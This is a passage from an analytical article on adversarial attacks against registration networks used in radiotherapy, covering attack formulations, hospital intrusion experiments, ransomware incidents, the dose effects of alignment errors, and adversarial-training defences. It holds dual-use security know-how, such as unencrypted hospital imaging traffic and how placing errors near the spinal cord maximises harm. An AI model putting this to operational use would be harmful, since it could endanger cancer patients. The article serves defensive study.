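The planning CT is therefore easier to reach, but an attacker who alters it before treatment doesn't yet have the CBCT. The perturbation has to work for whatever CBCT comes next. If $c$ is the planning CT and $b_1,\dots,b_K$ are plausible CBCTs of the same patient, the attacker solves

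$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}E\big(g_\theta(c+\delta,\;b_k)\big)$$

A universal perturbation for one patient should be easier to find than one that works on every patient, because the planning CT stays the same and the anatomy changes only a little between sessions. From the second session on, the attacker could use the patient's earlier CBCTs as examples if the clinic archives them. Nobody appears to have tried this on a registration network.

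### What researchers have shown in a hospital

Mirsky and colleagues tested one of these routes with a hospital's permission. They waited at night until cleaners opened the doors, then connected a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a bank card, between the CT scanner's workstation and the hospital network. Installing it took 30 seconds. They hid the device under a floor panel and could control it by Wi-Fi from a waiting room about 20 metres away.

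The researchers then scanned a medical dummy. The workstation sent the scan twice, once without encryption to a web viewer and once to the archive over a connection that should have been encrypted. The device could read both. Within ten minutes it had also picked up the usernames and passwords of more than 27 members of staff. When the researchers asked, they learned that hospitals don't commonly encrypt this traffic, partly because old scanners and databases can't handle encryption. Another reason, Mirsky said in HSToday, is that the internal network usually isn't connected to the internet, though he pointed out that an intruder can still get in through the hospital's Wi-Fi or by plugging in a device.

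In a separate experiment, the team trained a network to add lung tumours to CT scans or remove them, and asked three radiologists to read 70 altered and 30 authentic scans. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with an added tumour and judged 94% of those whose tumour had been erased from the scan to be healthy. After learning of the attack, they still misdiagnosed 60% of the added tumours and 87% of the removed ones.

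The software cut out a small cube of tissue and redrew it. This was not an adversarial perturbation, because the altered image showed something false. But a device in the same position could add a perturbation with less computation, since a precomputed pattern needs only one addition per voxel. The hospital test showed that an attacker can get a device into that position, but it did not involve a patient's scan, a radiotherapy image or a registration network. *Medical Device Image*, a briefing by the US health department (HHS), says the software can tamper with "CT and MRI scanning equipment", which goes further than the experiment. The scanner worked normally, and the device handled the data only after it had left the workstation.

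Some medical image archives can be reached over the internet. Mirsky and colleagues found 1,849 DICOM servers and 842 PACS servers exposed online. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* cites a 2020 investigation that found more than 45 million medical images on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries. The same paper notes that DICOM has serious security gaps because it was designed before cybersecurity was a concern. These counts are several years old, and being able to view an exposed image does not necessarily mean being able to change it. However, Mirsky and colleagues cite a researcher at the security company McAfee who used a web portal to view and modify a patient's 3D scan.

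### Cyberattacks that stopped radiotherapy

In April 2021, intruders breached the cloud storage of Elekta, a Swedish maker of radiotherapy machines and software. The breach disrupted service at about 42 US healthcare sites, according to an Elekta spokesman quoted in *Cyber Attack Disrupts Cancer Treatments* (Healthcare Facilities Today, 2021). At Yale New Haven Health, about 200 patients went without treatment for six days (*YNHHS pauses radiotherapy treatment for six days after software breach*, Yale Daily News). *Cancer Patients Diverted After Cyber-Attack on MedTech Firm* (Infosecurity Magazine) mentions reports of ransomware, which encrypts files so that criminals can demand money for the key. Three months later, Elekta had still not said whether the attack was ransomware or only an attempt to steal data (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021).

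The following month, an attack on Ireland's health service stopped radiotherapy in all of the country's public departments (Flavin, O'Toole and colleagues, *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy*, 2022). Joyce, Lyons and colleagues count 101 patients with disrupted treatment at Cork University Hospital. Another 2021 attack left New Zealand without radiotherapy services for almost three weeks, according to the US professional society ASTRO.

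These attacks continued in 2026. In January, the AZ Monica hospital in Antwerp cancelled 70 operations in a day and could not perform MRI scans, though Techzine's *Belgian hospital cancels more surgeries 24 hours after cyberattack* (2026) doesn't mention radiotherapy. In November, a suspected ransomware attack encrypted databases at the University Hospital of Guadeloupe. *Suspected ransomware attack disrupts cancer treatments, surgeries at Guadeloupe hospital* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the hospital suspended radiotherapy over safety concerns.

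Criminals encrypted treatment plans, doses and planning images at Guatemala's national cancer institute, and about 194 patients had to stop radiotherapy, according to Prensa Libre's *Hackers secuestran información del Incán, exigen dinero y afectan radioterapias*. The institute decided not to treat anyone until it could be sure the plans were correct.

None of these accounts describes an altered image. The attackers locked data, stole it or forced staff to shut systems down. A lack of reports is weaker evidence that perturbations haven't occurred than it would be for ransomware, because staff would find no ransom note and might attribute a wrong alignment to ordinary software error.

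### Would an attacker bother?

The computers that register the day's images are often isolated from the rest of the hospital network. *Are you ready for a cyberattack?* describes a department with one accelerator where malware from the hospital network fully compromised the planning server in March 2021. The accelerator and its imaging systems were not compromised because they were behind the vendor's firewall, switched off or outside the hospital's domain. The accelerators in Guatemala were not compromised either. An intruder who gets into the archive may therefore never reach the CBCT.

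Someone who can alter the planning CT also has easier ways to do harm. A DICOM file stores the position of each slice alongside the pixels, so an intruder could shift the whole scan by 5 mm by editing a few numbers. They could also change the plan, swap two patients' files or encrypt everything with ransomware. *Enhancing cyberattack resiliency through the radiotherapy backup and recovery dashboard tool* lists delays, treatments that end early and a higher chance of error on restart as consequences of ransomware. A missed session can let a tumour grow. An adversarial perturbation needs the same access, plus a copy of the registration network or a good substitute. It also works only at a clinic that uses such a network, and few clinics have been shown to use one.

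Such an attack would also make little money. The motives in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* include false insurance claims, unnecessary prescriptions and biased drug trials, which depend on a wrong diagnosis or test result, and nobody profits that way from a misplaced beam. Dong and colleagues, who surveyed attacks on medical networks, concede that it is "difficult to imagine how these adversarial attacks could be operationalized" against diagnostic systems. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that attackers could profit by secretly altering a few scans and demanding payment to reveal which ones. But criminals could make that threat after cruder edits, or without altering anything.

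The usual argument for perturbing an image is that the change leaves no visible trace. A clinic soon notices ransomware and stops treating, so much of the harm comes from delay. With a perturbed image, treatment would continue with the beam in the wrong place. Editing the slice positions instead could give an intruder away, because the scan would no longer line up with the contours drawn on it.

Comparing an altered file with a clean copy would reveal every changed pixel, and a digital signature would show that the file had been changed. The change may also be visible. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, a perturbation budget of 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or 1% of the full brightness range, was already visible on chest X-rays when the researchers compared the altered and original images side by side, though they call it subtle.

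The sceptics are probably right that today's criminals have better options. A stronger reason to study these attacks is that they show how a network can fail, and some of the same failures may occur without an attacker.

### Attacks without the network's weights

An intruder in the archive usually would not have the manufacturer's weights and would have to compute the perturbation on a substitute network. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* tests such perturbations on classifiers for eye photographs, chest X-rays and tissue slides, using the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent at the 0.02 budget. The table gives the target network's AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen diseased image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, which is 0.5 for guessing. All the networks started from random weights, and the two sets of training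 images came from the same source but did not overlap.

| Substitute network | Eye photographs | Chest X-rays | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same design, same training images | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same design, different training images | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Different design, same training images | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different design, different training images | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

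The attack worked best when the substitute closely resembled the target, and lost much of its effect when both the design and the images differed. When the researchers randomly shuffled the pixels of each perturbation, keeping the size of every change, the AUC for chest X-rays stayed at 0.75, so noise did not cause the damage.

Pre-training strongly affected how well the attack worked. Developers often start from weights trained on ImageNet, a public collection of everyday photographs. When both networks started from these weights, the attack reduced the AUC for eye photographs from 0.94 to zero if the networks had the same design, and to 0.24 if their designs differed. On tissue slides, where pre-training brought no benefit, it made the attack less effective. For chest X-ray networks trained from random weights on about 4,000 images, the attack lowered the AUC only from 0.64 to 0.63, although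 these networks were also less accurate to begin with.

The researchers conclude that medical systems "may not be very easy to attack" in this setting. If the result carries over to registration, a manufacturer that trains a published design such as VoxelMorph on private scans would face the conditions in the table's third row, where the attack still did considerable damage. A manufacturer that builds on publicly available weights could be more vulnerable.

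A classifier's AUC says little about millimetres, but the linear estimator from earlier gives a rough idea of what an attacker loses. A matched pattern moved its output by 3.28 mm, with every weight contributing equally. If the substitute's weights have the same sign as the target's at a fraction $q$ of the pixels, the rest work against the attacker, and the shift becomes

$$(2q-1)\times 3.28\ \text{mm}$$

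With 80% agreement the shift is 1.97 mm, and with 60% it is 0.66 mm. The smaller shift is still about 50 times what random noise of the same size as the perturbation typically causes, but it would be harmless at a 2 mm tolerance.

The attacker also has to guess what the software does to an image before the network receives it. If the software averages blocks of 2 × 2 × 2 voxels to save memory, a pattern whose signs vary independently from voxel to voxel loses about two thirds of its strength. An attacker who knows about the averaging can avoid this loss by changing all eight voxels in a block in the same direction.

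### Smooth brightness changes

A scanner is very unlikely to produce a pixel-by-pixel adversarial pattern by accident, but smooth changes in brightness are common. In *Bias Field Poses a Threat to DNN-Based X-Ray Recognition*, Tian, Guo and colleagues (2020) asked whether a bias field, the gradual change in brightness mentioned earlier for MRI, could fool networks that diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays. They multiplied each image by a field and used the network's gradient to adjust the field's shape. To keep the field smooth, they built it from a polynomial with a few dozen coefficients and bent it slightly with a grid of control points.

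With access to the weights, attacks using smooth fields succeeded against the three networks on 34% to 39% of images. Iterated attacks that could change each pixel separately succeeded on 94% to 100%, and the one-step sign method on 29% to 68%. Requiring smoothness therefore lowered the success rate considerably, but a plausible-looking brightness change still reversed the diagnosis for about a third of the images. When the researchers removed the polynomial's lowest-order terms, which describe the broadest changes across the image, the success rate fell by about half. Removing these terms also left fewer adjustable coefficients, so the loss of broad changes may not fully explain the drop.

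The smooth fields fooled networks other than the one they were computed on in 6% to 20% of cases, compared with at most 2.5% for the pixel-by-pixel attacks. Tian and colleagues suggest that realistic changes expose weaknesses that different networks share. Their pixel-by-pixel attacks may also have been poorly set up to fool other networks, because in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* similar attacks clearly reduced the performance of chest X-ray classifiers of a different design.

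An attacker designed these fields. To estimate how often a natural one would come close, suppose a disturbance is a random mixture of $k$ unrelated patterns with a fixed overall size. For a linear estimator, its typical effect is $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the worst mixture's effect. Pixel noise typically has only 1/256 of the worst-case effect, as in the earlier example, and will never come near half. A smooth field made of 25 patterns typically has a fifth of the worst-case effect, and about one random field in a hundred exceeds half. Smooth disturbances in ordinary scans would therefore come much closer to the worst smooth field than random noise comes to the worst pixel pattern. However, even the worst smooth field may have little effect, since its contributions largely cancel out if the network's weights change sign from one pixel to the next.

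The direct evidence on registration is limited but consistent with this. Kolenbrander and colleagues found that VoxelMorph was sensitive to bias fields, even though they hadn't chosen the fields to cause harm. Nobody appears to have searched for the bias field that harms a registration network most. CBCT would be a natural place to look, because scattered X-rays tend to darken the middle of the image. Metal implants add streaks, which neither estimate covers because they are neither smooth nor random.

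Natural brightness changes also tend to persist from scan to scan. Scatter affects the same patient in much the same way each day, and an uneven detector affects every patient until someone recalibrates it. If such a pattern causes a registration error, the error will recur in the same direction at each session instead of averaging out.

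## What would a wrong registration do to the treatment?

The harm depends on what the clinic uses the registration for. If it sets the couch shift, an error puts radiation in the wrong place within minutes, and that dose can't be removed. An error in a dose total causes harm only once a physician acts on it.

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have calculated how an adversarial registration error would change the dose. However, researchers have often calculated the effect of ordinary positioning errors, and their results are relevant because the dose doesn't depend on why a patient is 2 mm out of place. These results show how much harm an error of a given size would do, but not how large an error an attack could cause.

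### Couch shifts

In spinal SBRT, the tumour may lie right next to the spinal cord, so the plan makes the dose fall steeply between them. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Submillimeter alignment of more than three contiguous vertebrae in spinal SRS/SBRT*, calculated how small alignment errors would change the dose in two patients. Both plans gave 27 gray (Gy, the unit of absorbed dose) in three sessions. They moved the beam's aiming point by 1 or 2 mm in the vertical direction, along which the dose falls off sharply. The table gives the maximum dose to each organ in Gy.

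| Organ | Physician's limit | No error | 1 mm error | 2 mm error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal cord | 18 | 16.7 | 18.8 | 21.2 |
| Oesophagus | 24 | 22.5 | 24.0 | 25.7 |
| Cauda equina (the nerves below the cord) | 21 | 20.9 | 21.7 | 22.7 |

A 2 mm error broke all three limits. It also raised the cord dose above 20 Gy, the maximum over three sessions that a review of 1,400 patients recommends to keep the risk of cord injury below 1%. Most patients would still escape injury at a dose slightly above that. These figures assume the same error at every session. If the error occurred at only one of the three sessions, the cord would receive at most about 18.2 Gy, over the physician's limit but under 20 Gy.

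Mian, Thomas and colleagues (2016), in *Timely stereotactic body radiotherapy (SBRT) for spine metastases*, tested a 2 mm shift towards the cord on plans for 14 spinal tumours, each giving 16 Gy in a single session. The cord dose rose by an average of 20% in plans that shaped the beam finely and 10% in simpler plans with five beams. The shift pushed the cord dose over its limit in three of the finely shaped plans and one of the simpler ones. Finely shaped plans treat the tumour more fully because their dose falls off more steeply, but the steep fall-off also makes them more sensitive to a wrong shift.

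The direction and location of the error matter as much as its size. Nearly all the danger to the cord in Wang's patient came from the error at one vertebra. Two vertebrae further down, the same 2 mm error changed the cord's maximum dose by only 0.2 Gy. *Conventionally-fractionated image-guided intensity modulated radiotherapy (IG-IMRT)* reports that in a spinal plan, simulated errors along the length of the spine hardly affected the cord, while an error towards it raised the maximum dose to 68 Gy. But lengthwise errors are dangerous when a clinic treats the whole brain and spine with several beams joined end to end. *Evaluating the positional uncertainty of intrafraction, adjacent fields, and daily setup* reports that a 2 mm lengthwise shift could reduce the lowest dose in the target to 60% of the planned value. An attacker would therefore need to know the treatment plan as well as the registration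 network to do the most damage with a small error.

Some shifts are too small to matter clinically. *The sensitivity of gamma-index method to the positioning errors of high-definition MLC* simulated errors in the positions of the metal leaves that shape the beam. These are machine errors, but moving all the leaves the same way displaces the dose much as a wrong couch shift would. A radiation oncologist specialising in spinal SBRT reviewed the resulting doses and judged a 1 mm shift tolerable.

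Wrong angles can also reduce the dose to the tumour. *How much rotational error is clinically acceptable for single‐isocenter/two‐lesion lung SBRT treatment* examined 17 patients whose plans treated two lung tumours at once, with the beams centred on a single point. Rotations of 3° reduced the share of the target that received the full dose by an average of 3.3% to 8.2%, depending on the axis, and by 16.7% in the worst case. Average losses stayed within 5% for rotations of up to 1°.

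If an attack made the network report that no shift was needed, the patient would stay where the therapists had first placed them. Aoyama, Koide and colleagues estimate in *Pain severity and setup error in palliative radiotherapy for spinal metastases* that a first session without image guidance needs margins of about 1.0 cm in the neck and 1.5 cm lower down the spine. These margins are far larger than the 2 mm in these SBRT simulations, though SBRT patients usually lie in closer-fitting supports.

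Staff can correct a wrong shift until the beam comes on. After that, the clinic can compensate at later sessions by giving an underdosed tumour more radiation or by reducing the dose near an organ that received too much. Single-session treatment does not allow these adjustments.

### Gating and tracking

Gating software turns the beam on and off according to the tumour's estimated position, while tracking software moves the beam to follow it. An error in either affects the dose immediately. Suppose the beam may run only while the tumour is within 2 mm of its planned position, and the network always places the tumour 3 mm too far towards the head. The beam will then run when the tumour is between 1 and 5 mm from its planned position, towards the feet. If the error keeps the beam off instead, the session takes longer but no radiation is misdirected.

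A brief error matters little for a photon beam that covers the whole tumour at once. A five-minute session at 30 images a second has 9,000 frames, so an attack that fools the network in 90 of them affects about 1% of the dose, while a constant offset affects all of it. For this reason, *Target margin design through analyzing a large cohort of clinical log data*, a study of a robotic tracking system, counts each session's average tracking error as systematic and the scatter around that average as random.

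Many proton machines treat the tumour spot by spot and layer by layer, so timing matters more. Li and colleagues report that Hitachi's synchrotron can take one to two seconds to change the beam's depth, a timescale similar to breathing. The movements of the beam and tumour can then combine to give some spots too much dose and others too little, which a fixed margin can't prevent. Even a few seconds of wrong tracking could put much of one layer in the wrong place.

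Widening the gate can also increase the required margin by more than the added width. *Correlation between the setting of gating window width and setup accuracy* compared gates of 3 and 4 mm for breast cancer patients who held their breath during treatment. In the worst direction, the 4 mm gate required a margin of 10.2 mm and the 3 mm gate required 7.3 mm. Other differences between the two patient groups may have contributed.

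### Contour transfer

A wrong contour lasts longer than a wrong couch shift. If registration places the outline of the spinal cord 2 mm from the real cord, the planning software will protect the wrong strip of tissue, and the plan will appear to meet every limit. Accurate daily alignment then reproduces the mistake. The UK's Radiotherapy Board (2021) notes in its guidance *On target 2* that most systematic errors enter at planning and recur at every session. Daily imaging reduces most other errors but does not correct outlining errors, so these become the largest part of the total.

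If a physician spots a wrongly transferred contour before the first session, they can redraw it, and the patient loses only time. But if the clinic adapts the plan to each day's anatomy, the error can affect treatment within minutes.

Registration errors can be large even without an attack. Kheil, Risser and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of classical and deep-learning deformable registration*, studied 170 patients treated with SBRT for liver tumours. They transferred organ outlines from an MRI to CT scans showing six phases of breathing. One design used a single network for the whole task, while the other used one network to align the MRI with the scan taken after breathing out and a second to follow the motion to the other phases. They trained both designs with outlines of the liver, spleen and kidneys, then tested them on 16 other patients. The table compares both designs with the best-performing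 setting of NiftyReg, a conventional package. The distance column gives the 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance, which is the largest gap between two outlines after excluding the worst 5% of gaps.

| Method | Dice, trained organs | Dice, all organs | Distance, all organs | Time per registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid only | 0.62 | 0.60 | 22.1 mm | – |
| Single network | 0.71 | 0.62 | 21.0 mm | 0.09 s |
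| Two networks | 0.69 | 0.61 | 21.3 mm | 0.15 s |
| NiftyReg | 0.74 | 0.71 | 17.7 mm | 59 s |

The networks were hundreds of times faster, but averaged over all organs they were barely more accurate than rigid registration. They slightly outperformed NiftyReg on the liver, with a Dice overlap of 0.86 against 0.84, but did worse on the heart (0.70 against 0.78), which wasn't outlined in their training data. They did better than NiftyReg on image pairs that started badly aligned and worse on pairs that started well aligned.

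The distance of about 2 cm is an average over many organs, some only partly visible in both scans, and the researchers didn't transfer any tumour outlines. It therefore doesn't mean that the beam would miss a liver tumour by 2 cm. The researchers also didn't recalculate the dose, and they say the results don't yet establish clinical readiness. But if an attack moved an outline by a further 3 mm, that shift would be small compared with these ordinary errors.

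A network can also reduce dose errors in normal use. In *Deep-learning-based image registration and automatic segmentation*, Han, Greer and colleagues transferred outlines from planning CTs to CBCTs for 40 patients with pancreatic cancer and estimated the dose to the most heavily irradiated 5 cm³ of small bowel. Their network's error, measured against outlines drawn by physicians, was 39% smaller than one conventional algorithm's. A clinic that rejected networks solely because of possible attacks could therefore have larger everyday errors.

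### Dose accumulation

When software adds up the dose from several sessions, a wrong displacement field changes the record but not the dose the patient has received. If the vector at voxel $\mathbf{p}$ is wrong by $\mathbf{e}$, the software reads the day's dose $D$ from the wrong place. The resulting error is roughly

$$\Delta D(\mathbf{p})\approx\nabla D\cdot\mathbf{e}$$

where $\nabla D$ is how steeply the dose changes there. In the middle of a tumour with an even dose, a 3 mm error changes almost nothing. Near the cord of Wang's patient, the dose over the whole course changed by about 2.2 Gy per millimetre, so the same error at every session could make the recorded total wrong by 6.6 Gy.

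*Personalising Deformable Image Registration with Clinical Context and Deformation History* (2026) measured this kind of error on synthetic cases with known deformations. Transferring the dose without deformable registration gave a mean error of 1.83% of the dose scale. Demons, a conventional algorithm, reduced it to 1.43%, and the paper's network reduced it to 0.72%. These figures are low partly because they average over many voxels, and an attack could concentrate its error where the dose changes steeply.

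Repeating the registration with different settings can show the uncertainty in a dose total. *A practical probabilistic framework for deformable image registration uncertainty* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers produced 63 displacement fields this way. At each voxel, they drew an ellipsoid around the likely positions and found the highest and lowest dose inside it. This range shows how much the result depends on the settings, but it could be narrow and still exclude the true dose if a perturbation pushed all 63 fields in the same direction.

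Errors in this use are the easiest of the four to correct, because the clinic can repeat the calculation if it has kept the original scans. But before the error is found, a physician might raise the remaining doses in the mistaken belief that the cord will stay under its limit, or rely on the wrong total years later when treating the same area again.

### Photons and protons

Photons pass through the patient and lose intensity gradually, whereas protons stop at a depth that depends on the tissue they cross. According to Li and colleagues, a 1 cm change in depth alters the dose from a typical photon beam by about 3% beyond the depth where the dose peaks. Near the end of a proton beam's range, the same change can alter the dose by up to 90%.

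The comparison applies to changes in the tissue along the beam's path. If a wrong couch shift moves the whole patient 1 cm towards the source, a proton beam still crosses the same tissue and stops at almost the same place in the body. A sideways shift can be worse. If part of the beam crosses 10 mm of lung with a quarter of the density of water, where the plan expected 10 mm of tumour, the protons have enough energy left to cross another 7.5 mm of water, so they travel 30 mm further through lung. A photon beam's dose would change by only about 2%.

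Photon treatments are still vulnerable to registration errors. The 3% figure applies only to depth, and the edges of a photon beam can be very sharp. Wang's patient received photons, and a 2 mm error raised the maximum cord dose by 27%.

### What a margin allows for

Clinics expect some misalignment, so they irradiate a margin around the tumour. A widely used recipe by van Herk and co-workers sets it at

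$$M=2.5\,\Sigma+0.7\,\sigma$$

Each patient has an average positioning error over the course of treatment. $\Sigma$, the systematic spread, is the standard deviation of these averages across patients. $\sigma$, the random spread, measures how much a patient's error varies from session to session around their average. The recipe is meant to give at least 90% of patients a minimum tumour dose of 95% of the prescription. If both spreads are 1 mm, the margin is 3.2 mm.

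Systematic errors need a larger margin because they displace the dose in the same direction each time, while random errors mostly blur its edges. The factor is 2.5 because 90% of patients' average errors are shorter than $2.5\,\Sigma$ if those errors are normally distributed with the same spread in all three dimensions. The recipe leaves out rotations and changes of shape.

It also assumes that patients' average errors scatter around zero. A perturbation that pushes every registration in the same direction adds a bias, which moves the centre of that scatter. The Radiotherapy Board allows clinics to ignore an average error across all patients if it is below $0.4\,\Sigma$, or 0.4 mm in this example. With a bias of 1 mm, the share of patients whose average error stays within 2.5 mm falls from 90% to 80%. The share is 52% with a bias of 2 mm and 19% with a bias of 3 mm, which is slightly less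 than the 3.28 mm shift calculated earlier for the linear estimator. If an altered planning CT causes the same bias at every session for a single patient, these percentages give the chance that the patient's average error stays within 2.5 mm.

A clinic that knew about the bias could correct it or widen the margin. *Quantifying 6D tumor motion and calculating PTV margins during liver stereotactic radiotherapy* includes a recipe that adds the average error directly to the margin. But a clinic that measured its errors before the attack would have no reason to add anything, and it would still miss the bias if it measured its errors again with the affected network.

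### One bad session in five or in thirty

Random errors have less chance to cancel out in a short course of treatment. *Investigating Setup Error Differences between Conventional and Ultra‐Hypofractionated Whole Pelvis Radiation Therapy* uses an adjustment that moves part of the random error into the systematic term when there are only $N$ sessions:

$$\Sigma_{\text{eff}}^2=\Sigma^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{N},\qquad \sigma_{\text{eff}}^2=\sigma^2\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

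With systematic and random spreads of 1 mm each, the margin is 3.23 mm for thirty sessions, 3.36 mm for five and 3.54 mm for one. The number of sessions makes a larger difference when random errors dominate. Copeland, Barron and Fontenot (2021), in *Analytical setup margin for spinal stereotactic body radiotherapy based on measured errors*, used a different method because van Herk's recipe may not suit SBRT. With a systematic spread of 0.61 mm and a random spread of 1.31 mm, they calculated a margin of 2.4 mm for five sessions and 3.6 mm for one.

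These adjustments cover ordinary variation rather than a single large error. Suppose a successful attack shifts the patient by 10 mm in one session. The average error over the course changes by 2 mm if there are five sessions, but by only 0.33 mm if there are thirty. If the beam completely misses one edge of the tumour in that session, the edge loses 20% of its total dose in the shorter course and 3.3% in the longer one, so only the longer course still meets the 95% target.

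One bad session also does more harm to healthy tissue in a short course. Such a course might give 30 Gy in five sessions of 6 Gy, while a conventional one might give 60 Gy in thirty sessions of 2 Gy. If the error puts the spinal cord in the full beam for one session, the cord receives three times the dose in the short course. The damage rises faster than the dose. In the standard linear-quadratic model, the effect of a dose $d$ on nerve tissue is proportional to $d\,(1+d/2)$, assuming a sensitivity constant of 2 Gy. That gives 24 for a 6 Gy session and 4 for a 2 Gy session, a sixfold difference.

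### What a margin can't absorb

A margin allows for small errors that vary between sessions, and for systematic errors within the range the clinic measured. It isn't meant to allow for what the Radiotherapy Board calls gross errors, which are large enough to severely underdose the tumour or severely overdose an organ. The board requires staff to detect and correct these before treatment. A registration that aligns the images to the wrong vertebra would be one example.

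The margin around a tumour also protects only the tumour. Widening it brings the high dose closer to nearby organs, so clinics have to compromise where the tumour almost touches an organ, and the margin is often smallest where a millimetre of error would do the most harm. Copeland and colleagues describe a common practice in spinal SBRT of adding at most 2 mm and reducing that near the spinal cord, while some clinics add no margin.

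Planners can put a separate margin around the spinal cord. *MR-LINAC, a New Partner in Radiation Oncology* cites a study that used MRI to measure how much the cord moves in 21 spinal SBRT patients. Without a margin, the cord received between 0.6% and 13.8% too much dose in 62% of cases. A 2 mm margin kept the dose within the plan. But the cord's movement uses up some of that margin, which leaves less room for a registration error in the same direction.

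## Can a registration network be made resistant?

A registration network can probably be made resistant to some extent, but nobody appears to have tested a defence against adversarial attacks on a medical one. In related tasks, adversarial training has made networks harder to fool, but sometimes less accurate on ordinary images. Filters that clean the input help mainly against attackers who don't know about them. Mathematical guarantees exist for networks that output numbers, but only for perturbations much smaller than those in the attacks described so far. Digital signatures protect the image file instead of the network.

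The closest work on registration deals with ordinary image defects. Liu and colleagues trained networks on imperfect or mismatched images, but computed the loss on images where the similarity measure is reliable. For instance, a network could receive a scan with an artefact while the loss compares clean versions of the two images. They applied the method to brain MRI and lung CT. Although it isn't a defence against attacks, using different images for the network's input and the loss would also be useful in adversarial training.

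### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause within the perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues expressed this as a minimax problem, which for a registration network becomes

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(f,m,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta_f\|_\infty\le\epsilon,\;\|\delta_m\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L\big(g_\theta(f+\delta_f,\;m+\delta_m),\,y\big)\Big]$$

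Here $y$ is the true alignment and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training pairs. The maximum inside the brackets is the attack, and the minimum outside is the training. Software alternates between the two:

1. It takes a training pair with a known alignment.
2. It keeps the weights fixed and runs a few steps of projected gradient descent to find a harmful perturbation.
3. It keeps the altered images fixed and adjusts the weights to bring the output closer to the true alignment.
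4. It moves to the next pair and computes a new perturbation against the updated weights.

The perturbations used for retraining have to be recomputed each time the network changes. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) first retrained their network on perturbations computed against its previous version, and it became no more robust.

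Deformable networks usually train without a known alignment, so their developers would need a different loss. They could apply the displacement field predicted from the altered images to the clean moving image, then compare the result with the clean fixed image. This keeps brightness changes alone from raising the loss.

There seem to be no published timings for adversarial training on 3D image pairs, but the training time can be roughly estimated from the number of attack steps. Each attack step takes about as much work as an ordinary training step. With ten attack steps, each update takes about eleven times as long, so two days of training become about three weeks. A one-step attack would only double the training time, but the network might still fail against an attack with more steps. Memory is less of a problem, because the perturbations to both images take up only about 55 megabytes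 for brain volumes of the size VoxelMorph used. Once trained, the network runs as fast as it would with ordinary training.

### How much it helps

Early medical evidence comes from segmentation. *Robustifying deep networks for image segmentation* (2019) reports that robustness improved significantly with adversarial training and with defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the first one's output probabilities. *Volumetric Medical Image Segmentation* (2020) reports that adversarial training helped 3D networks, so the method is at least feasible on whole volumes.

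Balli and colleagues' network is used in place of human observers when physicists choose CT settings. It searches images of a plastic test object for a faint cylindrical insert, scores how confidently a person would see it, and outputs the coordinates of its centre. Because these coordinates are continuous, the network is more like a registration network than a pure classifier is.

The one-step sign method changed the network's score on up to 75% of images, with perturbations the researchers describe as imperceptible. At moderate perturbation sizes, it caused a localisation error on about 42% of images. An iterative attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that works changed the score on 52% of images and caused a localisation error on 55%.

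The researchers then retrained the network with equal weight on clean and perturbed images. The iterative attack's success rate fell to 7%, or to 13% when the training also included perturbations aimed at the position. The sign method almost never changed the score at perturbation budgets up to about 0.01, but it succeeded on about 60% of images at a budget of 0.1. Agreement with human observers on clean images didn't change significantly.

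This is the most encouraging result for a continuous output, but the task was simple. The test object has a plain background and at most one insert per image, while a registration network for the abdomen must handle moving bowel, breathing and missing tissue. The 7% figure also applies to only one attack, and the sign method had a much higher success rate at a larger budget.

### The cost on clean images

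The linear estimator from earlier shows why robustness may reduce accuracy. If its error on a clean image is $e$, the worst squared error within the budget is

$$\Big(|e|+\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|\Big)^2$$

Adversarial training therefore reduces the total size of the weights. Some weights may not help measure real shifts, and removing those doesn't reduce accuracy, but shrinking the useful weights does. If training shrinks every weight by 10%, the worst-case effect of a 0.01 perturbation falls from 3.28 mm to 2.95 mm, but the estimator measures a real shift of 10 mm as 9 mm.

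Schrodi and colleagues measured how adversarial training affects optical flow networks' accuracy on clean images. They fine-tuned three networks on attacked and unattacked versions of 194 pairs of street scenes, computing new perturbations throughout. All three became more robust, even against a stronger attack not used in training. But RAFT's average error on clean images rose from 5.47 pixels to 5.96 after training at a perturbation budget of 0.002, 7.13 at 0.005, 8.96 at 0.01 and 10.15 at 0.02.

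The researchers say that the training had "little negative effect" on most of their networks. That is fair for the smallest budget, where RAFT's error rose by 9%, but at the largest budget it rose by 86%. Training at a small budget didn't significantly improve robustness at a large one, so developers who need robustness at a large budget can't avoid the larger increase in error that way.

Xie and colleagues measured a mean target registration error of 1.91 mm between CBCTs. If a registration network lost accuracy in the same proportion as RAFT did at a budget of 0.005, that error would rise to about 2.5 mm. The larger error would affect every patient, even if no one attacked the clinic. A manufacturer that thinks an attack is unlikely could reasonably decline to trade accuracy for resistance.

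Adversarial training has had mixed results in medical classifiers. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites an experiment in which a perturbation of 0.004, about one grey level in 256, cut accuracy to 25.6% on CT, 23.9% on mammograms and 6.4% on MRI. According to the review, adversarial training rarely restores the original performance and often lowers overall accuracy. In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) found no significant loss on X-rays with a modified form of adversarial training. Many networks rescale their internal values using the average and spread of the current batch of images, and Han and colleagues calculated these separately for clean and altered images. Developers of registration networks could try the same modification.

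### Cleaning the input

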